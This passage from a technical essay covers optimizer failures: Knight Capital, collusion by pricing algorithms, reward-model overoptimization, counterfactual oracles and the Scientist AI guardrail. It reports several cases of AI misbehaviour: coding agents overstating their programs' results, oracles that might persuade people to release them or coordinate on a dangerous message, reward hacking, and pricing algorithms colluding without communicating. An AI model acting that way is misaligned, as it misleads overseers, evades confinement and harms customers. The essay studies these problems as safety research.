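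The exchange's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' own pauses removed potential buyers and left the sell orders in place. Regulators responded with a rule that halted trading in a share for five minutes on every American market if the share's price moved 10% within five minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short, market-wide pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening.

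### The server that missed an update

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over \$460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after its staff failed to install a program on all of its servers. The program worked correctly on the servers that had it. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

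Knight had written new code for the router that sends its customers' orders to exchanges. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made this function stop when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned the old function on. When customers' orders arrived with the switch set, seven servers handled them properly, but the eighth ran the old function, which kept sending orders and did not stop.

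The router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up owning about \$3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing another \$3.15 billion worth. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made them run the old function too.

This was a deployment fault, not a search failure. Testing the new code would not have prevented it, because the eighth server was running different code. A check by a second technician could have prevented it, as could acting on the 97 automatic emails mentioning the error that Knight's system sent before the market opened.

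The mistake was so expensive because the system was in direct contact with the market. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a \$2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. An automatic cutoff would not have fixed the fault, but it would have ended the losses early, at whatever point the firm chose.

### High prices without an agreement

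Pricing algorithms can harm customers without malfunctioning. In a competitive market, a seller that raises its price loses customers to its rivals. If the sellers raise their prices together, they all earn more, but each can then gain by undercutting the others. Sellers have traditionally prevented this undercutting with secret agreements, which are illegal in most countries.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple learning algorithms could reach high prices without communicating. Two simulated firms repeatedly choose among 15 prices. Each uses Q-learning, keeping a table with an estimated value for every price $p$ in every situation $s$, where $s$ is the pair of prices the firms charged last time. After earning a profit $\pi$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the algorithm updates one entry:

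$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\big].$$

Here $\alpha$, set at 0.15, controls how fast the table changes, and $\delta$, set at 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The algorithm tries random prices often at first and less often over time.

With a unit cost of 1, competition would bring the price to about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reports a replication with 1,024 pairs of algorithms in which the average price was about 1.78, roughly two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

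Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish each other for undercutting. When the experimenter forces one algorithm to undercut for a single period, the other cuts its price too, and then both gradually return to the high price. The replication found the same pattern. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, so the punishment appears to be an effective deterrent.

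Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then stopped the learning and tested that interpretation:

- They forced one algorithm to *raise* its price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs the other still cut its own, as earlier researchers had also found.
- They calculated the best possible strategy against each algorithm's partner. It earned 17.5% more on average than what the algorithm was doing, so undercutting would pay if done well.
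- They paired algorithms from separate training runs. The average price fell to about 1.53, which removed 80% of the markup over the competitive price.

On this evidence, prices stayed high because the algorithms stopped experimenting before they learned to profit from cutting them. The gain still available from a price cut was smaller, at 10.4%, in five pairs trained under Calvano and colleagues' original stopping rule, but five pairs are too few for a precise figure.

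The last test is relevant to isolation because most of the high price came from learning against one particular rival. An algorithm trained separately and then frozen kept little of the increase against a new opponent. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews earlier work with a similar result. But separate training doesn't fully prevent collusion. When Calvano and colleagues let re-paired algorithms keep learning, the extra profit dropped from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain and then partly recovered. In another experiment, algorithms that could observe only their own last price continued to collude with opponents they hadn't trained against. And if two shops buy the same pricing software, its developer may have trained the copies against each other.

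### Petrol stations and a million price changes

Field evidence suggests that something similar happens in real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations as pricing software spread. Where two stations competed, margins rose after both adopted the software but not after only one did. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) puts the increase at almost a third, building up over about two years. Stations choose when to adopt software, so other changes could have affected their margins. That explanation is less likely because a general rise in margins should also have appeared where only one station adopted.

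It is less clear that the stations' software learned the way the simulated firms did. Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed about a million periods, and petrol prices in the German study changed about once an hour, so the same training would take about 114 years. Frick tried a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, which can apply what it learns about one price to similar prices. It could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly changes, which is still almost three times as long as the German margins took to rise. In 36% of Frick's simulations, neither firm could gain from a one-period price cut, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso consider that test too weak.

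A company could avoid the wait by training its algorithm in a simulator, but the algorithm would then face an unfamiliar opponent, because its real rival would not be the one it trained against. Together, the two objections make it doubtful that learned punishments explain the petrol prices.

The simulated markets are also very simple, usually with two similar firms and steady demand. Theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion gets harder with more firms. The results also depend on details of the design. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso gave the algorithms 200 possible prices instead of 15, with the same amount of training, the markup fell from about 64% to 23% of the difference between the competitive and monopoly prices. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a study in which prices became competitive once the algorithms' feedback also included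 the profit they would have made at every other price.

High prices don't require learned punishments, however. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that a much simpler routine is enough, in which each firm estimates demand from its records and then sets the most profitable price. A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the delivery company and a rival have no costs, and the company's daily demand, in thousands of parcels, is

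$$q_1 = 10 - 2p_1 + p_2,$$

where $p_1$ is its own price and $p_2$ the rival's. The rival's demand has the same form. If both understood this, competition would bring each price to 3.33. But suppose that both have always raised prices together before Christmas and cut them together afterwards, and that each leaves the other's price out of its analysis. The records then fit $q_1 = 10 - p_1$ perfectly. Customers appear half as sensitive to price as they really are, and the best price appears to be 5, which is what a monopolist owning both companies would charge.

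As with the shopping-centre schedules, this can happen on an isolated computer, and the mistake won't show up in the records as long as the two prices move together.

In simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, learning algorithms that traded on private information earned more than they would have under competition, without communicating with each other. Sometimes they did so through learned punishments, and sometimes because they all stopped trading aggressively after a few unlucky losses.

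### Limits for programs that nobody tested together

Firms could try to find such problems by testing their programs against each other before use, but few trading firms would hand their programs to competitors. According to Duffy, more than 250 firms were active in the E-Mini market around the Flash Crash, and testing every pair of 250 programs would take 31,125 tests. Testing in pairs would still miss events like the crash, which involved many firms at once.

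An exchange can stop trading after a sudden fall, and a broker can cap its total exposure, without knowing how any firm's program works. These limits work against fast, visible failures. They would not have helped drivers in Germany, where fuel prices changed only hourly and margins rose over two years.

Slow harm of that kind calls for limits on what the algorithms learn from each other. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that breaking up pairs, for example when a new competitor enters, destroys the coordination between algorithms that have stopped learning. Algorithms that keep learning from live prices can rebuild it. Regulators may also struggle to justify intervening. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that many countries ban only explicit agreements, and an auditor who doesn't know the seller's costs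 can mistake a high price for a competitive one. Examining one company's program alone may not help, since most of the markup in the re-pairing experiment disappeared when the algorithm lost its partner.

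## Errors caused by too little contact with the world

Isolation can also cause errors, because an optimizer that receives no results from the world has to rely on a substitute, such as a simulator or a scoring model trained on old records. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to choose an option that the substitute misjudges.

Say the delivery company trains a model on its records to predict a route's cost per parcel. The recorded routes have 40 to 80 stops, and within that range longer routes were cheaper. The model therefore predicts that a 140-stop route would be cheaper still, although its driver would have to work 15 hours. A short search that makes small changes to existing routes stays near 80 stops, where the model is about right, but a long search finds the 140-stop route and ranks it first. Unlike the loopholes in fixed tests, this error requires no bug, because the model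 fits every record the company has.

The search program makes this mistake because it doesn't receive results. A single trial run would expose the error. Staff could drive the route and enter the result, so the program wouldn't need permission to dispatch vans.

### More search, then worse results

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how search effort affects this kind of error. It studied reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people will prefer. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. A language model then wrote $n$ answers to each question, a small reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers checked how the large model scored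 that answer.

Picking the best of $n$ answers shifts the output away from what the language model would normally write. The researchers measured the shift by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If $d$ is the square root of that divergence, the true score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $a$ reflects the early gains from searching and $b$ the damage from searching too hard. The score peaks at $d = a/(2b)$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 147 answers.

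| Answers compared | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

At 24 million answers, the entire gain from the search is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

The decline is hard to explain by the kind of luck that inflates routing programs' scores, because more search would still raise the true score if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the decline to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and then favour answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. But the experiment left out any difference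 between how people rate answers and what they really want, so it may understate the error in practice.

The same pattern appears when developers train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much feedback a longer search needs. In their simplified model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the search may shift the output by a divergence of at most $K$, and people have made $M$ comparisons, the average gain is at most

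$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new question. Once the search effort $K$ exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. With $p = 1$, doubling the limit that 1,000 comparisons allow would take about 8 trillion. Since $K$ is roughly $\ln n - 1$ when choosing the best of $n$, the number of answers worth comparing grows roughly in proportion to the amount of human feedback.

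Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per question. The predicted curve closely fitted the best achievable scores, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Under either curve, a company that increases its search a thousandfold without collecting new feedback should expect little benefit and possibly a loss.

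### What cautious search gives up

Engineers face the same problem in offline design optimization, which looks for the best design using only a fixed set of past measurements. *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, a survey by Kim, Gu and Yuan (2025), describes how a search can exploit a model's inaccuracies in regions without data. Engineers often have good reasons to work this way, since new measurements can be expensive for proteins and dangerous for aircraft, as Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*.

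Their remedy is to make the model pessimistic about designs that a search is likely to find. During training, they repeatedly start from recorded designs $x$ and change them in whatever direction raises the model's prediction $\hat f(x)$. If $D$ stands for the recorded designs, $y$ for their measured values and $\mu$ for the designs found this way, the model is the one that minimizes

$$\tfrac12 E_D\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\big(E_\mu[\hat f(x)] - E_D[\hat f(x)]\big).$$

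The first term rewards accuracy on the records. The second lowers predictions for designs the search found and raises them for recorded ones. In the delivery example, it would lower the predicted value of the 140-stop route. But if $\alpha$ is too large, the model predicts such low values for designs outside the records that the search can't leave the records, and the company would also miss a good 90-stop route.

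Comparing plain search results from Trabucco and colleagues with results for the conservative method from *Design-Bench* (2022) shows both the benefit and the drawback. Higher scores are better.

| Design task | Best recorded design | Plain search | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a simulated "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| Controller for a simulated hopping robot | 1.0 | 1.035 | 2.056 |
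| Superconducting material | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |

On the Ant robot task, plain search produced a design much worse than the best one already on file, and adding caution fixed this. On the superconductor task, adding caution lost about two-thirds of the improvement, though a laboratory might measure a different loss because the "true" scores came from another trained model. Trabucco and colleagues also scored each method by whichever of its 128 proposed designs did best on the true objective. A company could match these results only by testing all 128, which would itself be a round of contact with the world.

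Other methods limit the search more directly. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) rejects any wing too far from the 20 nearest designs in its training data, then checks the selected wings with 60 further runs. For language models, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that its caution penalty removes the decline at large $n$. It also criticizes an earlier method for rejecting good answers that were only slightly unfamiliar.

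Caution cannot supply missing information, however, and the ability to choose the next test can help an optimizer more than a huge archive of old ones. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews proofs that a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still be useless for finding the best design. One proof concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped. An optimizer that chooses each new measurement can find the minimum of such a function efficiently. But for some of these functions, with values between 0 and 1, no method that uses only stored random measurements can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, unless the number of measurements grows faster than any polynomial in the number of design variables. These are specially constructed worst cases, and the paper also shows that accuracy along the path of the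 search is enough for some optimizers.

Caution before release may not carry over to later training either. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model offline at three levels of caution, then continued training each version against a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose with caution, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the paper's explanation fits its measurements poorly.

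### Measuring the candidates that the search selects

A model's average accuracy doesn't indicate whether a search can safely rely on it, because the search uses only the predictions for the highest-ranked candidates. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) demonstrated this on three tasks where the true value of every candidate was known. Ma and Zhao trained two prediction models with the same procedure. The models overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates by more than a set tolerance. But when each model selected the candidate it rated highest out of 1,000, one never overrated its selection by that much and the other always did.

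In another experiment, a search that relied on a biased model without checking it gave a design a value of 0.43 when its real value was 0.34. When the researchers used biased predictions only to suggest candidates and based every conclusion on real measurements, the bias wasted tests but didn't corrupt the result.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the model's picks. In each round, the model chooses one candidate from a new pool of 100, and that candidate is measured. After 120 rounds, the results can certify a minimum value that most future picks will reach. All 12 certificates held in use. Between 3% and 10% of picks fell below the minimum, within the permitted 20%. A certificate expires when the model or the task changes. After Ma and Zhao changed the task, another 120 measurements were enough for a valid new certificate in all 24 cases. For the delivery company, this would mean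 about 120 supervised trial routes, and the search program would still not control any vans.

Robotics experiments suggest how much a better substitute for real contact can help. Developers can train a robot's control program inside a world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each action. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that such a program may learn to exploit the network's mistakes. In *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026), researchers repaired a world model and trained one control program in the original and another in the repaired version. Each program had 200 trials on a real robot, whose operator didn't know which program was running. The first succeeded in 46.0% of trials and the second in 76.5%. The repair used data from a simulator rather than from the robot, so designers can correct some errors without further contact with the world. *GroundedDream* (2026) used real data,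 training its world model on 80 recorded robot trajectories. Control programs trained in that model succeeded 12 percentage points more often than those trained in an unaligned model.

Fresh feedback also helps language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training, again with a large reward model in place of people. Each round, they collected new judgments of the latest model's answers and retrained the small reward model. With one round, true scores eventually fell below zero. In the comparison of ways to use the data, four rounds kept true scores positive even when the reward model learned only from the newest judgments, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data.

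Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Wolf and colleagues also found that language models that over-optimized early often failed to recover, so the most reliable method restarted from the original model each round. Late contact may therefore correct the scoring model without repairing what the optimizer has already produced.

### Programs that learned from games

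In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) tested the value of contact on a task much like designing an artifact upstream. They gave AI coding agents a description of a game, a way to play it and an empty file. Each agent had to write a program that would play without further help from an AI model. The researchers saved successive versions of each program and later ran them on held-out cases. The games included StarCraft II, a version of Civilization and an unpublished roguelike (a type of dungeon game) with 80 held-out starting conditions.

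Huang and Xiao tested what contact with the game contributed by comparing full access with two restricted arrangements. In one, the agent wrote the program in a single attempt, and in the other it worked only from the written description. Single attempts averaged at most 27% success, and working from the description changed little. Full access added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. With full access, GPT-6 Astra's programs won 97.9% of the held-out roguelike games.

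Access helped in one StarCraft II session. A program had won but used almost all the allowed time. The agent replayed the game with extra measurements and found that the program's army was wandering with no record of where the enemy's buildings were. After the agent added a systematic search of the map, the program won in 67% less time.

Agents often made poor use of the access they had. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent ended itself, it never tested the final program on a new case. In their final claims, agents also tended to report better results than their programs achieved in held-out tests. In one Civilization session, an agent worked out that its settlers were disappearing because of a lack of food, not enemy attacks, and fixed the problem, but the finished program still won only 2 of 16 games.

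Huang and Xiao then changed only the validation cases. They paused a session and continued it in two copies, one with the old cases and the other with new cases from the same source. They started 12 pairs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and nine finished. In all nine, the copy with new cases produced the better program, by an average of 12.4 percentage points, or about 10 more wins out of 80. The 95% confidence interval is 4.6 to 20.1 points.

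The experiment found no clear effect with two other models. At least half of the Claude Opus 5 sessions had already reached a perfect or near-perfect score, so there was little left to improve. Claude Sonnet 5 had more room to improve, but some of its agents never used the validation cases. New cases therefore seem to help only when an agent uses them and still has something to fix. The positive result comes from one model and one game.

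All of these results measure competence, not harm. Greater competence makes a program safer only where the danger is that it will fail. Losing at StarCraft II harms nobody, so playing it better doesn't make a program safer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, an optimizer with a fixed but wrong objective is safe while its behavior is simple or random, and that catastrophe results from extraordinary competence. If the delivery company's score counts only cost, real results will correct the error about 140-stop routes, but they will also help the search find routes that really are cheaper because they exhaust drivers, a harm the score ignores.

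### How much contact is enough

The agents in *Compiled Agency* could lose thousands of games without affecting anyone. A designer can often get much of the benefit of contact from a safe test environment like this, and can add exposure to the world gradually.

| Arrangement | Errors it can reveal | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe test environment | Those that the environment reproduces | Nobody outside the test |
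| Staged release | Also those that depend on real roads and customers | A few depots at first |
| Unrestricted action | Also those that appear only at full scale | Every depot |

A staged release limits some kinds of harm much more than others. Suppose a routing program fails on 1% of mornings at each depot, independently of the others. If the company installs it at 4 of its 200 depots, the first failure takes about 25 days to appear and usually affects one depot. If the company installs it everywhere, the first failures usually appear on the first day and affect an average of 2.3 depots. The difference is small if the company withdraws the program immediately. If withdrawal takes a week, the full release causes about 14 further failures, compared with 0.3 for the staged one. If the program instead fails at every depot on the first snowy morning, the staged release affects 4 depots instead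 of 200.

Unrestricted action supplies results fastest, but somebody still has to respond to them, as nobody did to Knight Capital's warning emails.

For most designs, the best way to correct errors while limiting exposure is to have the optimizer search in a test environment and have people measure the candidates it selects. Those measurements can improve the environment for the next search, with safeguards against the feedback loops that returning data can create. A staged release can then reveal faults that appear only with real customers or at a larger scale. Direct control is worth the extra exposure mainly when an answer loses its value within minutes, as when a road is suddenly blocked.

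This sequence works only if the company can tolerate the first real failure. An aircraft maker can't learn from a crash the way a delivery company learns from a late van, so it has to accept the lower performance of a conservative design.

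## Predictors that are never rewarded for consequences

An optimizer needs results from the world to correct its errors. But if those results also determine its score, it can raise the score by changing the world instead of describing it better. Several researchers have therefore tried to design predictors that learn about the world but gain nothing by influencing it. If such a design works, training does not reward the predictor for using the ways of influencing the world that confinement leaves open.

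### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) pessimistically assume that an oracle limited to answering questions is arbitrarily intelligent and maximizes its reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it. If release brings the highest reward, the oracle will give that answer.

Their "counterfactual oracle" removes this incentive by hiding a small share of the answers:

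1. Someone asks for a number, such as a company's profit next quarter, and the oracle answers.
2. Usually the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally an erasure occurs. Nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system waits for the true figure and scores the answer against it.

Let $F$ be the true figure, $o$ the answer, and $I_E$ a number that is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

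$$R = I_E\,S(F,o), \qquad \text{for example with } S(F,o) = -(F-o)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when $o = E[F \mid E]$, the average value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. The answer can't change $F$ when nobody reads it, and any answer that people do read gets zero reward, including one that persuades them to release the oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion from a diagram of causes and effects, in which the actual state of the world has no influence on the oracle's reward.

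Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 invented companies whose profits depend partly on what investors read. If a company would earn $b$ without a forecast, a published forecast of $o$ changes its profit to $0.7b + 0.6o$. For a company that would earn 6, a published forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle scored on its published forecasts could publish 10.5 instead, which would be exactly right because $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$.

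A small neural network that learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased predicted almost perfectly the profits companies earned when no one read the forecast. Its published forecasts were still too low, because each company earned 30% more than the forecast once it was published.

### Questions that do not fit

Collecting training examples from erased answers takes many questions. If the delivery company erases one answer in 100, it has to ask 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 training examples, and it gets no answer to those 1,000. The automatic system must also be able to find the truth without anyone's help. For example, to ask whether a medical treatment will work, people must commit to testing it even when they never see the answer.

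Using more than one oracle can undo the design. Suppose staff ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the second oracle predicts 6, the profit becomes 7.8, so the first learns to predict 7.8. If both oracles learn this way, their forecasts climb through 8.88 and 9.53 towards the self-fulfilling forecast of 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure.

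Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, has a similar problem. It can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. If people trust any message of up to 5 bits, they might ask two oracles to each provide half of a 10-bit answer. Each half comes from a list of 32 messages considered safe, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If the reward for the first half depends on the second, the oracles can earn more reward by assembling a dangerous message together.

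Even when the counterfactual oracle works perfectly, it predicts only what would happen if nobody read its answer. This is useful for warnings. A company that asks how many crashes to expect at a junction wants to know how many would occur if it did nothing, so that it can prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that predictions of risks should lead people to prevent what was predicted, and proposes a version of the oracle in which erasures happen only inside its planning model.

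A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which makes it less useful for writing a schedule. Drivers take 10 minutes at the shopping centre when their schedule allows no time for the stop, so an oracle that learned from such trips would answer 10. If the depot then printed 10 in the schedule, the stop would take 15. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to such predictions because the assumption that nobody learns the answer is false as soon as someone reads it.

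### The Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle already has bad goals and deny it any benefit from pursuing them. The Scientist AI is an attempt to stop such goals from forming. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is now building it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the ability to act. They aim for a system that is very intelligent but has little in the way of goals or ability to act.

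A language model that learns to imitate people may also copy their drives, such as self-preservation. To avoid this, the Scientist AI design first changes the training data, so that most text appears as a claim that somebody made. If a driver writes that a bridge is closed, the data show that the driver made this claim at that time. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements appear as facts.

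Whether the bridge is closed becomes a hidden variable, and the predictor must give it a probability in order to explain the message. Suppose the bridge is closed on 2% of mornings. Drivers report a closure on 90% of those mornings, and on 3% of the others as an excuse for being late. After one report, the probability that the bridge is closed is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.03} \approx 38\%.$$

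A second, independent report raises the probability to about 95%, but a driver who repeats a colleague's excuse barely changes it. Bengio and colleagues describe what this conversion of the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it.

The training objective extends the bridge calculation to every question. Let $P_0$ be the prior (the probabilities before any data) and $D$ the fixed training data. The target for a statement $y$ in context $x$ is the Bayesian posterior $P(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D)$. The objective is zero only if the predictor $Q$ matches this posterior on every question. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest because only the prior and the data determine its answers, though the answers can still be wrong.

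Nobody can compute the posterior exactly. A second component, the Explainer, therefore proposes a few possible explanations $z$, and the predictor averages over them:

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z).$$

If the bridge is reported closed, the explanations must include the possibility that it really is closed. The Explainer may also generate misleading explanations, because the predictor determines how much weight each one gets.

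### Who chooses among self-fulfilling answers

The Scientist AI doesn't need erased rounds. It learns to predict what would happen if the system released a given answer, and it receives no training signal from the predicted effects. For the shopping centre, it would learn that the stop takes 10 minutes plus half the scheduled time. The scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor, then looks for an answer that stays correct after its release, which here is 20 minutes.

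Some questions have several self-fulfilling answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each turn out to be accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between probable failure and probable success. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose, and require it to follow explicit, audited rules, such as picking the answer with the lower predicted harm.

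Heitzig considers any such choice a decision about the founder's future and proposes reporting a set of values determined by a fixed mathematical rule. For the shopping centre, the rule would give the range from 10 to 20 minutes, if a range never affects drivers more than the single values in it would. But people still have to choose the rule. In one version of the startup example, the founder's chance is 40% without a forecast. The smallest permitted set then includes 10% but not 80% or 90%, while a more even-handed rule gives the whole range from 10% to 90%.

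### Consequence invariance

Consequence invariance requires that training never reward, penalize or select a predictor for what happens because of its answers. This applies to the objective, each update and the choice among saved versions. It therefore also rules out an outer loop that favours learners whose predictions have changed their own data. Results of deployment may be included in the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

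People could still break the rule without changing the training code. If LawZero developed several predictors and kept the one whose forecasts had led to the best results for its customers, it would be choosing a predictor for the consequences of its forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues also define the property mathematically. Take any relabelling $\sigma$ of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in a future coin toss. The objective $J$ must satisfy

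$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q),$$

where $\sigma Q$ is the predictor with its questions relabelled in the same way, and the training updates must treat the two predictors alike. An objective that favoured a predictor for causing heads would fail this test, because swapping the labels would change its value.

This protection has gaps. In the paper's main example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released prediction affects the direction. The relabelling swaps up and down. A predictor that passes the test can't steer the number to 5 from every position, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5 from the mirrored positions. But it can steer the number to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries in the situation, and most real outcomes have no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues add that the property is hard to verify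 from a predictor's behaviour alone.

### The guardrail

Before the scaffold releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of a harmful event $H$, which people have defined, with and without the release. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of $H$ by at least a threshold $\alpha$:

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ge \alpha, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

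If releasing an answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 1.5%, the difference is about 0.41 on a natural-log scale, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the answer. The guardrail takes consequences into account, but it acts after training and follows a rule that people can read. This approach depends on silence being the safe option, which may not be true when someone asks whether to evacuate a building.

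Limiting the risk added by each answer doesn't limit the total risk from many answers. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that raises the log-odds of harm by more than 0.1. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.09 and the effects add up, the guardrail allows all of them, and the probability of harm rises from 1% to about 48%. The safety argument therefore includes a second limit, on the total risk added by all the answers.

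### The theorem and what it assumes

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would exceed that second limit. They group predictors into narrow bands by their loss, meaning how far they are from the honest posterior overall. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C$ the largest factor by which training increases that fraction in any band. The theorem is that, at every training step,

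$$P(\text{training has produced a dangerous predictor}) \le C\,R.$$

If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines. In each band the dangerous fraction is at most $CR$, so the average over all bands is too. All the difficulty lies in showing that $C$ and $R$ are small, and the wider argument needs several other assumptions:

| Assumption | What could happen if it is false |
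|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss before training | $R$ is large, and the bound says little |
| Training does not concentrate on them, and reaches only predictors that were possible at the start | $C$ is large, or no finite $C$ exists |
| Training is consequence-invariant | Training could favour dangerous predictors directly |
| The honest posterior is the objective's only minimum, and training includes enough questions about harm | Training could end at a different predictor, or a low loss could hide errors about harm |
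| Nobody has built the prior or the data to steer the posterior towards harm | A perfectly honest predictor could be dangerous |
| The honest posterior stays within the second limit when used behind the guardrail | Risks that the guardrail permits could add up |
| The scaffold chooses only by explicit, audited rules | Hidden goals could enter through the scaffold |

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimates. A predictor that recommends a toxic substance therefore doesn't count as dangerous if nothing in the data suggests that the substance is toxic.

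### How rare dangerous predictors might be

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To severely harm 100 users, the chatbot might have to send each of them 100 harmful replies, and the guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), a talk on the same programme, similarly argues that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

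The exponent depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. If one misconception, such as underrating harm that builds up slowly, causes all 10,000 errors, the 1% of predictors with that misconception make all of them. Shared errors seem more likely than independent ones, since neural networks reuse the same internal features for many questions. Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. They also concede in an appendix that harmful errors may not be rare if they lie in directions that barely affect the loss.

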